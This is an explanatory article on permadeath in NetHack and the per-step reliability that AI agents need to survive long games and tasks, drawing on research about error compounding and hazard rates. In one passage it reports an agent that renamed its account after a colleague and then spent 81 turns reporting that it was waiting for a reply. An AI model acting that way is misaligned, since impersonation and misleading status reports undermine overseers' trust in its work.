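# Permanent death and irreversible errors in long roguelike games played by AI agents

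## What does permanent death mean in a roguelike, and how long is a game?

A roguelike is a turn-based computer game in which a single character explores a dungeon with randomly generated levels. If the character dies, it stays dead. The genre takes its name from Rogue, a 1980 game that drew its dungeon in letters and punctuation marks on a terminal screen. Over the next two decades, students and programmers wrote hundreds of variants, including Moria, Angband and Hack. NetHack, which grew out of Hack, is the roguelike AI researchers have used most. It is still in development, and its maintainers, the NetHack DevTeam (2026), released version 5.0.0 on May 2, 2026.

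Permadeath, short for permanent death, means that players cannot restore a dead character and have to start again with a new one in a new dungeon. One game, from the first turn to death or victory, is called a run (AI papers often call it an episode). Permadeath makes a long roguelike a severe test for an AI agent (a program that picks its own actions in pursuit of a goal), because one fatal turn ends the run even after ten thousand good ones.

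### Where permadeath came from, and how games enforce it

Early versions of Rogue had no way to save, so a player had to finish in one sitting. When the developers added saving, they found players reloading the same file until things went well, so they made the game delete the file on loading. Michael Toy, one of the developers, has said that they wanted every decision to matter and were not trying to make the game painful. Nearly every descendant of Rogue kept the mechanism.

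*A Guide to the Mazes of Menace*, NetHack's official manual, explains that the save command suspends play and closes the program, and that the game deletes the saved file once the player has restored it (Raymond and Stephenson, 2026). No command saves the position and lets play continue, and there is no undo. Only one copy of the run exists at any moment, either on disk or in the running program, so when a character dies, the player has no saved file to restore.

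A player can get around permanent death by copying save files. As NetHackWiki's *Save scumming* explains, the player saves the game, copies the file to another directory, plays on until the character dies, and then copies the file back. The page describes this as cheating. It works only on the player's own machine, because players cannot access the save files on a public server. NetHack also has a legitimate practice setting called explore mode, which NetHackWiki presents as a lower-risk way for beginners to learn the basics. In this mode, the player may keep the save file after restoring it, but the run earns no score.

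Death is less final in most other games. Some let the character respawn, which brings it back to life without resetting the world. Others let the player reload a checkpoint, which returns the whole world to a state saved before the mistake.

Minecraft, a game of building and survival, normally lets players respawn after they die. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) set four AI agents the goal of killing the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game. The agents succeeded in 27 hours and 14 minutes and died 605 times, or about once per player every eleven minutes. Teammates recovered items that dead agents had lost, and the team kept its progress. If each agent had had only one life, the attempt would have ended at the fourth death.

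### A game of NetHack in outline

*Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026), an account from the software-testing company Antithesis, describes how a character wins NetHack. The character starts on the top floor of the dungeon, descends roughly fifty levels to Moloch's Sanctum at the bottom, takes the Amulet of Yendor from a high priest there, and climbs all the way back up. Leaving the dungeon with the Amulet leads to the Elemental Planes. From there the character must reach the Astral Plane, find the high altar of its own god and offer the Amulet on it. The god then makes the character a demigod, which is why players call winning "ascending".

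The main route down has side branches, such as the Gnomish Mines, that end and force the character to climb back out. The game saves each level to disk when the character leaves and restores it on return, with its monsters frozen in the meantime. A character who avoids a dangerous monster on the way down may therefore meet it again on the way up.

Four quantities govern whether a character lives.

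Hit points measure how much damage it can take before it dies. They return with rest, and certain magical items and spells also restore them. Experience levels measure how strong the character has become: killing monsters earns points, and at certain totals the character gains a level, after which it fights better and withstands magical attacks better. (Dungeon levels are a different thing and count depth.)

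A character who finds no food starves, so a player cannot rest to full health after every fight. The status line at the bottom of the screen shows hunger in stages, from Satiated through Hungry and Weak to Fainting. A character who eats when already satiated can choke to death.

Praying to their god can save a character who is starving or nearly dead. But Raymond and Stephenson warn against praying too soon after earlier help, and the game counts entering the dungeon alive as earlier help, so a prayer in the first few turns is likely to go badly.

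A character with full hit points can still be a few turns from death if it has a fatal condition. Raymond and Stephenson list five: turning to stone, turning into slime, strangulation, acute food poisoning and terminal illness.

### Why a memorised route does not help

Permadeath is more than a nuisance in NetHack because the levels are not fixed. If they were, a player killed in an ambush could start again and follow the same route, avoiding the corridor that led to it. After enough deaths, the player would eventually know how to win from start to finish.

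NetHack instead generates a new dungeon for every game. A number called the seed fixes the random events, and a new game normally gets a new seed. The appearance of magical items changes too, so the kind of potion that healed the last character may harm the next one. A player who loses a run keeps general knowledge, such as which monsters never to touch, and loses the particulars, such as where the stairs were. (A small exception: the game occasionally builds a level from the remains of an earlier run, which players call a "bones" level.)

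Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) value random generation for the same reason in *BALROG*, a set of game tests for language models. An agent is unlikely to meet the same instance twice, so it cannot get far by memorising.

The protection works only if players can't predict the randomness. In 2019 a bot called SWAGGINZZZ won NetHack by predicting the game's random number generator. Ryan and colleagues recount that it steered the generator with commands that took no game time, and that its win is still the fastest on one popular public server. A patch soon blocked this method.

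### How an AI agent plays the game

NetHack's developers wrote it for a person at a keyboard. The NetHack Learning Environment, published by Küttler and colleagues in 2020, lets a program, called the agent, play instead. The environment sends the agent an observation, which includes the map symbols, the character's statistics, the latest message and the inventory. The agent responds with one action, the game carries it out, and the environment sends the next observation.

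A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, reads and writes text, so it needs another layer of software to play. The NetHack Language Wrapper turns the raw observation into a written description of the surroundings and the character, and turns words such as "north" or "apply" into the game's commands. The software that shows the model the game, carries out its commands and keeps its notes is called a harness. Harnesses differ a great deal, and the harness may cause a death as much as the model does.

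BALROG uses a plain harness. The model gets the rules, a list of possible actions, a text map and a history of 16 observations, and has to answer with its next action. The harness reports an invalid answer to the model and carries out a default action instead, such as doing nothing or stepping north. This is harmless in an empty corridor, but next to a monster the character can lose hit points because of a wording mistake.

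The test also needed a way to score runs that end far short of victory, which in 2024 meant all of them. NetHack's own points are a poor guide, because winners finish with anything from a few hundred thousand to several million. Paglieri and colleagues therefore took a large set of human games and asked, for each dungeon level and each experience level, what share of the games that got that far ended in ascension. An agent's progression is the higher of its two results:

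progression = max(share of human wins after reaching dungeon level *d*, share of human wins after reaching experience level *x*)

Here *d* and *x* are the highest levels that the agent attained. The starting position counts as 0% and ascension as 100%.

So a progression of 2% means that about 2% of the human games that got as far as the agent went on to win, not that the agent explored 2% of the dungeon. The best model in the 2024 tests, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged about 1.5%, and the best single run by any model reached only dungeon level 3 and experience level 4.

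The score has two weaknesses as a measure of survival. It is based on the best level the agent reached, so dying a moment later doesn't lower it. Also, most humans who reach a deep level have prepared for it, but an agent that runs down the stairs with a weak character gets the same percentage despite having far worse prospects.

### Turns, actions, decisions and model calls

Writers on NetHack measure the length of a game in several units, and confusing one unit with another can make a calculation wrong by a factor of ten.

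A turn is one tick of the game's clock, shown after "T:" on the status line. An action is one command sent to the game. Often one action takes one turn, but a fast character can act more than once in a turn, because an action uses 12 movement points and a fast character receives more than that each turn. A post on TASVideos, a site for speed records made with software aids, describes a plan for a NetHack game in which the character takes the form of an air elemental and gets four or five actions per turn. Many commands, such as checking the inventory or dismissing a message, take no game time. Others can take many turns. For example, typing "10s" searches ten times, and the travel command walks the character along a whole path.

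A decision is one choice by the agent, and it may cover many actions. A model call is one request to the language model. In BALROG, each call produces one decision, and each decision is a single action. Other harnesses let the model order several actions at once. The Minecraft agents wrote programs, and 2,783 programs were enough for four players over more than a day. A harness can also use several calls for one decision, such as when the model checks its plan before acting.

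| Unit | What it counts | Number in a winning game |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | Ticks of the game clock | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Action | Commands sent to the game | Up to hundreds of thousands |
| Decision | Choices by the agent | As many as the actions in BALROG, far fewer with batching |
| Model call | Requests to the model | About one per decision, more if the harness adds checks |

The range for turns comes from Paglieri and colleagues, who also write that a win can involve "hundreds of thousands of steps". Hambro and colleagues used the same phrase in their report on a 2021 NetHack competition for AI agents. The number of steps is consistent with the range for turns if a step is an action, because many commands take no game time. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that the first recorded win by a language model, in September 2026, took 37,140 turns, which is in the middle of the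 range.

The number of decisions in a game has no typical value because it depends on the harness. Suppose a game lasts 40,000 turns and takes 200,000 actions, which the harness sends in batches of ten, making 20,000 decisions. If an agent makes one fatal mistake in that game, the same play gives a reliability of 99.9975% per turn, 99.9995% per action and 99.995% per decision.

### Death as an absorbing state

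Under permadeath, a character's death is what mathematicians call an absorbing state, one that a process cannot leave. If the character is dead on one turn, the probability that it is dead on the next is exactly 1. Most other trouble in NetHack is reversible, since a hungry character can eat, a wounded one can rest, and one that has gone too deep can often climb back up. Ascension is also absorbing because it ends the game. A run played to the end must finish in death or ascension, though a living character can also reach a dead end, a position from which it can no longer win.

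Write *D* for the probability that the character has died by a given step, and *h* for the hazard, which is the probability of dying at the next step for a character that is still alive. Then

*D* after the next step = *D* + (1 − *D*) × *h*

No term on the right-hand side is ever negative, so *D* never falls. Respawning would add a negative term, because some of the dead would return to play. Roguelikes have no respawning, so all an agent can do is keep *h* small at every remaining step.

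## How reliable must each turn be for a character to survive a whole game?

A tiny risk of death on each turn adds up to a large risk over a whole game. The total risk is easy to calculate if the risk per turn is constant and does not depend on what happened earlier.

### From one turn to 37,140

Let *p* be the probability that the character gets through one turn alive. It survives two turns with probability *p* × *p*, three turns with probability *p* × *p* × *p*, and so on:

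probability of surviving *N* turns = *p*^*N*

To find how long a character lasts with some chosen probability *s*, set *p*^*N* equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides. That gives *N* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and so

*N* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for language models carrying out long tasks and calls *N* the horizon length. For a 50% chance of survival, *N* is roughly 0.69 divided by the hazard.

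The first recorded NetHack win by a language model took 37,140 turns, which makes a convenient yardstick.

| Reliability per turn | Average turns per death | Chance of surviving 37,140 turns | Turns survived with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 in 14 quadrillion | 693 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 2.4% | 6,930 |
| 99.999% | 100,000 | 69% | 69,300 |
| 99.9999% | 1,000,000 | 96% | 693,000 |

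A score of 99.9% would be excellent on most tests, but a character played with that reliability per turn has almost no chance of surviving a whole game. Going from 99.99% to 99.999% adds only 0.009 percentage points per turn, but it raises the chance of survival from 2.4% to 69%. Sinha and colleagues' main argument is that such gains, which look negligible on a short test, can multiply the length of task that a model can finish.

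By the same formula, an even chance of surviving 37,140 turns requires a hazard of about one death per 53,600 turns, and a 90% chance requires about one per 352,500. A character with a hazard of one death per 37,140 turns survives a game of that length only 37% of the time, because a few characters that last several times as long raise the average lifespan.

An agent with many attempts can get its first win with much lower reliability per turn. At 99.99% per turn, it survives one game in 41, so it has a 92% chance of surviving at least one of 100 games. Readers therefore need to know how many games came before a single reported win to judge what it shows about the agent's reliability.

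### When the danger is uneven

No NetHack character faces the same danger on every turn. Walking down an empty corridor is nearly safe. Fighting a cockatrice, which turns anyone who touches it bare-handed to stone, is not. The general formula gives each turn its own hazard, *h*₁ for the first turn, *h*₂ for the second and so on:

probability of surviving *N* turns = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ)

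This product is exact even if earlier turns affect later ones, because each hazard is the probability of dying on a turn given that the character has survived until then. If all the hazards are equal, the product is again *p*^*N*.

When the chance of dying on each turn is small, the chance of surviving the whole game is close to *e*^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of those per-turn chances. An *H* of 0.69 gives about a 50% chance of survival and an *H* of 0.105 gives about 90%, regardless of how the risk is spread across the turns.

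Here is an invented but plausible game of 37,140 turns. The risk of death is one in a million on each of 30,000 quiet turns, one in 100,000 on each of 7,000 ordinary turns, and one in 200 on each of 140 desperate turns. Added up over the game, these risks come to 0.03, 0.07 and 0.70, which gives the character about a 45% chance of surviving. The desperate turns make up 0.4% of the game but account for seven eighths of the risk. Playing all the other turns perfectly would raise the chance of survival only to 50%, while halving the risk on the desperate turns alone would raise it to 64%.

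### Turns, actions or dangerous decisions

The required reliability also depends on what counts as a step. As before, assume 200,000 actions in batches of ten, now over 37,140 turns. Suppose also that only 300 decisions in the game are dangerous and that nothing else can kill the character. An even chance of survival then requires:

| Step | Number in the game | Reliability needed per step | One fatal mistake per |
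|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 200,000 | 99.99965% | 288,500 actions |
| Turn | 37,140 | 99.9981% | 53,600 turns |
| Decision (ten actions) | 20,000 | 99.9965% | 28,900 decisions |
| Dangerous decision | 300 | 99.77% | 433 dangerous decisions |

Every row describes the same agent with the same overall chance of survival. The last row is still demanding, even though it sounds far easier than the first. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each dangerous decision right has only a 5% chance of surviving all 300.

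*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single step count defines a long task. It gives the example of an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where to find some code. The agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two things it did outside its own notes mattered. It renamed the account it was using after the colleague, and it sent its question to the wrong person. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Although 96 of its 98 actions (98%) were harmless, it got both of the important ones wrong.

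In NetHack, an agent can raise its per-turn survival rate by idling, without getting any closer to winning. For example, searching an empty closet for a thousand turns adds a thousand nearly safe turns to its record.

AutoAscend, a bot that follows a priority list of hand-written routines, won the 2021 NetHack competition for AI agents. Across the 109,545 AutoAscend games collected in *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022), the median length was 20,414 turns. If the risk of death were the same on every turn, that median would imply an average of one death per 29,500 turns and a 28% chance of surviving 37,140 turns. But AutoAscend was nowhere near winning NetHack itself. *Dungeons and Data* lists descending the dungeon and retrieving the Amulet among the feats that bots of its kind could not yet manage.

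AutoAscend lived long because it stayed near the surface. *Katakomba* (2023), a set of research tools that sorts AutoAscend's games by character, gives a median of 42,400 turns for human Monks, who typically died on dungeon level 4. For dwarvish Archaeologists the median was 34,669 turns, and at least half of them died on level 1. (These may really be counts of recorded steps. They fit the median of 28,181 steps per game in *Dungeons and Data* better than the median of 20,414 turns.)

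Human players died more often per turn than AutoAscend did. Hambro and colleagues also collected 1,511,228 games that 48,454 people played on nethack.alt.org, a public server, between 2009 and 2020. The median human game lasted 3,766 turns, which implies one death per 5,400 turns. AutoAscend averaged about five times as many turns per death. The median human game took 1,724 recorded steps, and by that count AutoAscend lasted sixteen times as long per death. The gap is wider in steps because people heavily use commands that cover many turns at once. Yet people won about 22,000 of their games.

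Counting only dangerous decisions removes the reward for idling, but somebody has to judge which decisions were dangerous, and often that becomes clear only after the character is dead. The count also depends on skill, since a good player avoids many dangerous decisions altogether. If a careful agent meets 100 dangerous decisions in a game and gets 99.3% of them right, and a bold agent meets 300 and gets 99.77% right, both survive about half their games, even though the bold agent's error rate per decision is only a third of the careful agent's.

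A useful measure must relate risk to progress. One example is the probability that the character dies before reaching the next milestone.

### How often people win

Humans win about 0.45% of standard NetHack games on public servers. As of April 9, 2026, NetHack Scoreboard's *Combo Difficulty* (2026), a page of statistics from those servers, listed 42,925 ascensions (wins) in 9,498,108 games. Most of those games come from one server, nethack.alt.org, which accounted for about 8.5 million as of December 2025.

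Other counts are higher. A revised version of *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023), a paper on training language models to play, reports about 0.96% for games on nethack.alt.org in January 2024. The share in *Dungeons and Data* is 1.5%, partly because Hambro and colleagues filtered out empty and trivial games.

Win rates depend heavily on which games are counted. Some players start a game, look at what the character has, and quit at once if they don't like it. NetHack Scoreboard calls these "scum" games and counts them separately. It lists one player with 214 wins in 931 games, a win rate of 23%, which drops to 4.4% if that player's 3,882 scum games are included. Not every player is trying to survive, either. NetHackWiki's *Notable players* describes one who ends most games by trying to mount a horse, slipping and dying, on the first turn if possible, because the resulting message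 is funny.

So the public average is a poor guide to what a serious player can do. Another player on NetHack Scoreboard won 24 of 46 games, or 52%. In a one-month tournament on Hardfought, another public server, one player won 9 of 12 games, while a different player took 637 games to win 10. Twelve games are too few to estimate a win rate precisely, and 9 wins would be consistent with anything from about 43% to 95%. *Marvin. I hate Marvin* (vapidave, 2010), a post on the forum MetaFilter, gives a second-hand win rate of 81.4% for an expert called marvin. It also quotes marvin on a win that took 143 tries under self-imposed rules that banned weapons, reading and prayer, among other things.

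A win rate implies a hazard of one death per N turns, where N is 37,140 divided by the negative natural logarithm of the win rate. This assumes that every game takes 37,140 turns to win and that every loss is a death.

| Games | Share won | Implied turns per death |
|---|---|---|
| All standard games on public servers | 0.45% | 6,900 |
| Human games in *Dungeons and Data* | 1.5% | 8,800 |
| Player with 214 wins in 931 games | 23% | 25,000 |
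| Player with 24 wins in 46 games | 52% | 57,000 |
| marvin, 2010 | 81% | 180,000 |
| A player who wins nine games in ten | 90% | 352,500 |

The risk of dying on each turn differs much less between players than their win rates do. The player who won 24 of 46 games wins 115 times as often as the public, but their risk per turn is only about one-eighth of the public's.

The conversion is rough. That player's two most recent wins took 54,830 and 50,581 turns, and assuming a typical length of 52,700 would put the hazard closer to one death per 81,000 turns. The public figure is even rougher because it averages over players with very different win rates. If 99 players in 100 never won and the hundredth won half the time, the group would win 0.5% of its games, even though no individual player had that win rate.

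The data in *Dungeons and Data* can test the assumption that every turn carries the same risk of death. The median human game implies one death per 5,400 turns, and at that constant rate only 0.1% of games would last 37,140 turns. People actually won 1.5% of games. Hambro and colleagues describe a very uneven spread of ability, with many short, poor games and a long tail of expert games that account for the wins.

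### How much of death is luck?

A win rate mixes skill with luck, because some dungeons are easier than others. Long winning streaks help separate the two. According to NetHackWiki, Tariru holds the record with 61 consecutive wins. The previous record holder, Adeon, won 29 in a row, and Grasshopper won 19 without using "Elbereth", a word that scares off most monsters when engraved on the floor. Berry won 13 in a row during a 2012 tournament, using every character class.

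To have an even chance of winning the next 61 games, a player needs a win rate of 98.9%, or one death per 3.3 million turns. Tariru's true win rate was probably lower, since a record streak is the best stretch of many games. Tariru won more than 200 games in one year, so suppose there were 300 games in which the streak could have occurred. A player who wins 90% of the time would have about a 4% chance of such a streak, and one who wins 95% would have about a 48% chance. A win rate of at least 90% is therefore a reasonable estimate.

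A high win rate limits how many losses can be due to bad luck. In *Is Every Game of Slay the Spire Winnable?*, an essay on a card game with permanent death, forgottenarbiter points out that any strategy's win rate is a lower bound on the best possible one. If 30% of NetHack games killed the character whatever the player did, nobody could win 90% of them over the long run. Tariru's record suggests that at most about one game in ten is unwinnable for an expert from the start. Since 99.5% of games on public servers end without a win, most of the characters that die there could have survived with a better player.

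forgottenarbiter also separates two questions that are easy to confuse, with Minesweeper as the example. Every Minesweeper board is winnable for someone who already knows where the mines are, but even a perfect player who doesn't know must sometimes guess. Streaks bear on the perfect player's problem, which is also the agent's, since neither can see the dungeon in advance. They leave open whether the few games that experts lose were winnable with foresight.

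A random ambush may well decide which turn is a novice's last. But an expert would usually have arrived with more hit points, a way to escape, or enough suspicion to take another route, so the same bad roll would have done less harm.

Players of other roguelikes report much the same. In *How reliably can an experienced player win?* (2016), a forum thread about Dungeon Crawl, one experienced player estimates a win rate close to 100% and cites winning streaks of more than 20 games. That player's best streak was four, which they blame on losing focus and playing too fast. By this account, anyone with long experience can win at least 90% of games if they play slowly and methodically and tolerate tedium well.

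The NetHack records fit that explanation. The player with 214 wins in 931 games once won 13 in a row. At a constant win rate of 23%, the chance of a streak that long anywhere in 931 games is below one in 200,000, so this player must have been far better, or far more careful, at some times than at others. The player with 24 wins in 46 games won seven in a row up to August 22, 2025. About two hours after the seventh win, the next character died on turn 48 from eating a rotten kobold corpse, even though a character is not hungry that early in the game.

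### What the formula assumes

Sinha and colleagues state two simplifying assumptions behind *p*^*N*. One is that reliability is constant and independent from step to step. They drop this assumption after the derivation because they found that models became less accurate as a task went on. The product of separate hazards does not require it.

The other assumption is that the model never corrects itself, so any single error ruins the task. That is wrong for most errors in NetHack, where a character can take a bad step, lose some hit points and recover. The formula therefore works only if *p* is the probability of surviving a step, not of choosing the right move. An agent that blundered on 1% of its turns, with one blunder in 500 being fatal, would have a hazard of one in 50,000 per turn. It would survive 37,140 turns 48% of the time, despite making about 370 mistakes. Halving the share of blunders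 that are fatal would improve its chances as much as halving the number of blunders.

The formula also treats the length of the game as fixed, although the player partly controls it. NetHackWiki's *Speed ascension* puts most players' first wins between 50,000 and 100,000 turns. A careful player who has read up on the game can win in under 50,000, but nobody can win in fewer than 2,000, because one requirement for winning takes at least that long to meet. A shorter game is safer only if hurrying doesn't raise the hazard per turn too much. At a constant 99.99% chance of surviving each turn, a character survives 2,000 turns 82% of the time and 37,140 turns 2.4% of the time. But a character that hurries downstairs meets dangerous monsters while it is still weak. Spending 10,000 turns gaining levels and equipment adds a little risk early and greatly reduces it later. An agent should therefore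 judge a detour by its effect on the total hazard of the game, which can fall even as the number of turns rises.

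## Does one mistake make the next one more likely?

One mistake usually makes the next more likely. In tests on arithmetic, software engineering and computer use, language-model agents were more likely to go wrong if they had gone wrong earlier in the same run. The formula *p*^*N* doesn't account for this, and it can overstate or understate an agent's chance of success, depending largely on how often the agent recovers. None of these tests used a roguelike, so applying their results to NetHack takes some inference.

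### Models that read their own errors

Sinha and colleagues looked for the effect in a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

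Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, even though earlier mistakes didn't count against later turns. A turn was scored as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

Accuracy could have fallen because the text the model had to read was getting longer, or because it contained more mistakes. To find out, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that a language model, having learned to continue text in a likely way, tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

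Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed almost perfectly after a long, correct history, but planted errors still made them worse. Reasoning helped. Qwen3 models that think in writing before they answer were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that do not reason, while telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

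This is the strongest evidence that one error can cause another, because the experimenters chose where to put the errors. It may apply less to current agents, most of which reason before acting. But addition is also an unusually easy task to recover in, because an old wrong total does not make the next sum any harder, whereas a blunder in a game changes the position the agent has to play from.

### Mistakes come in clusters

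In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated a computer through a terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and the software and computer-use runs had a label for every step. A step counted as wrong only if it was a bad choice given the evidence the agent had at the time.

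| Task | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

At the same overall error rate, clustering like this improves an agent's chance of survival, because the mistakes fall into fewer stretches of the run. If the two software figures are all that matter, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If errors were independent at that rate, an agent would have a 25% chance of getting through 28 steps (the average for these software tasks) without a mistake. With clustering, the chance is 43%.

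Clustering does, however, make consecutive errors more common. Two wrong steps in a row would begin at 0.23% of steps if errors were independent, but begin at 1.9% with clustering. For three in a row, the figures are 0.011% and 0.78%, a seventyfold difference. So for a given average error rate, clustering helps an agent that any single mistake would kill, and hurts one that can survive a mistake but not several in succession. A healthy NetHack character is usually in the second group, since it can lose a third of its hit points to a bad decision and survive if the next two decisions are good.

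The table does not prove that the earlier mistake caused the later one. An agent facing a task beyond its ability will get step after step wrong regardless, so pooling hard tasks with easy ones makes it look as if one error leads to another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, raises this objection to most of the published evidence, except the planted errors of Sinha and colleagues and an analysis of repeated runs on Toolathlon, a set of tool-use tasks. That analysis compared runs by the same model on the same task. After a tool call that strayed from the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray too.

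After a first mistake, the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed that anything was wrong. Results varied widely by type of task. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time, because they had no comparable way to confirm a fix. When there was no visible sign of trouble, agents caught their own mistake in only about one run in seven.

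Agents can also notice a problem and still fail to recover from it. Wang and colleagues used Claude, an AI model, to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs. The usual response was to try again or make a new plan, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or plan behind the error, so agents often fell back into the same loop. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents recover in general.

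### Does accuracy fall over a long run?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models in 10,664 runs of four artificial tasks, such as keeping track of account balances. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, geometric decay (the *p*^*N* curve, which has constant accuracy per step) fitted the success rate better than a straight line or a sudden drop. Yet within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

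These seemingly contradictory results can both be true, because the success rate depends only on when the first error comes, while average accuracy also counts the steps after it. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after an error, so even if the chance of a first error were the same at every step, more runs would have gone wrong by the last third and average accuracy would fall. The drop from 0.58 to 0.44 is good evidence that errors persist, but weaker evidence that new errors become more likely.

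On the task most like exploring a dungeon, however, success rates fell faster than geometric decay predicts. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to inspect each point to learn where the next one was. Under geometric decay, doubling the length of the chain should square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time on chains of eight links, which predicts 76% on chains of sixteen, but it succeeded on only 13% of those. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, when the prediction was 45%. The scores are all consistent with about 15 attempts per length, so each is rough, but a drop from 87% to 13% is too large to be due to chance.

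Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, also report that reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks got harder and longer. They gave ten open models 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours, for 23,392 runs in all. They attribute the drop to correlated errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. In up to 19% of one model's runs, the pattern of tool calls suddenly became disorderly, which they call a meltdown.

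Their results also suggest that task length alone does not explain worse performance on long tasks. With partial credit for unfinished work, scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document-processing tasks. The long and short tasks differed in more than length, and the long software tasks were probably harder per minute of work.

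### The half-life of an agent

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. If so, one number, the half-life, would describe the agent's endurance, because its success rate would halve each time the task lengthened by that amount. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour ones. The paper used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, many of them in software, and timed people doing the same work.

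The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for an agent to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%:

length at 80% ÷ length at 50% = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes. If its chance of failing were the same in each minute of a task, it should have had an 80% success rate on tasks of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord judged to be within the margin of error. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that across models, the task length for 80% success was a quarter to a sixth of the length for 50% success. A constant chance of failure per minute predicts about a third.

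In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, *k*, for how the hazard changes with time:

success on a task of length *t* = *e*^(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

Here *λ* sets the overall timescale. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the half-life model holds. The hazard rises as the task goes on if *k* is above 1, and falls if *k* is below 1. The estimate of *k* for agents was around 0.6, so their hazard drops by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles. For people it was 0.37, which is a steeper fall.

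The choice of curve greatly affects estimates of what agents can do at high reliability. Under a constant hazard, an agent reaches 99% success on tasks 69 times shorter than those it completes half the time. Under a Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6, the tasks must be about 1,160 times shorter. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% length twenty times longer than the Weibull does, so Ord concludes that nobody really knows what agents can do at 99% reliability. Winning NetHack requires far more than 99% reliability per turn, so these curves are no basis for predicting a win. Time horizons also don't translate into length of play because, as METR (2026) points out, they measure how much human labour an agent can replace, not how long the agent can run.

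### Why a falling hazard may be an illusion

There is also a serious objection to treating the curve as a record of how risk changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure at every step, and the other half carry 1%. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. By step 30, nearly all attempts at the riskier tasks have failed, so most survivors are on the lower-risk tasks and the average risk has dropped to 1.5%, even though no task has become safer.

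Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that a Weibull curve with *k* below 1 is equally compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, as long as the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

Tasks do differ in difficulty. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the model GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks, but succeeded in all eight of eight attempts at the same task only 25% of the time. If the model had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. It must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and failed almost every time on others.

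Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no sign that the hazard falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in one of METR's two data sets, the evidence pointed against a falling hazard. But the calculation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps would be in a short task, and Zhao's experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

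In the first of them, Qwen3-8B carried out chains of calculations in which each step started from the previous result. It attempted 100 chains eight times each at 24 steps and again at 48 steps, and each 24-step chain was identical to the first half of its 48-step version. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short chains, but in only 573 of 800 attempts at the long ones. Further experiments traced most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on chains of 48 and 96 steps. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a fresh task, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to the level for short chains.

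Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing throughout, but it still did worse with a longer list. In the running-total test, reasoning had kept past errors from making new ones more likely in models of the same family. The tasks differed, but together the results suggest that eliminating self-conditioning would not make the risk per step constant.

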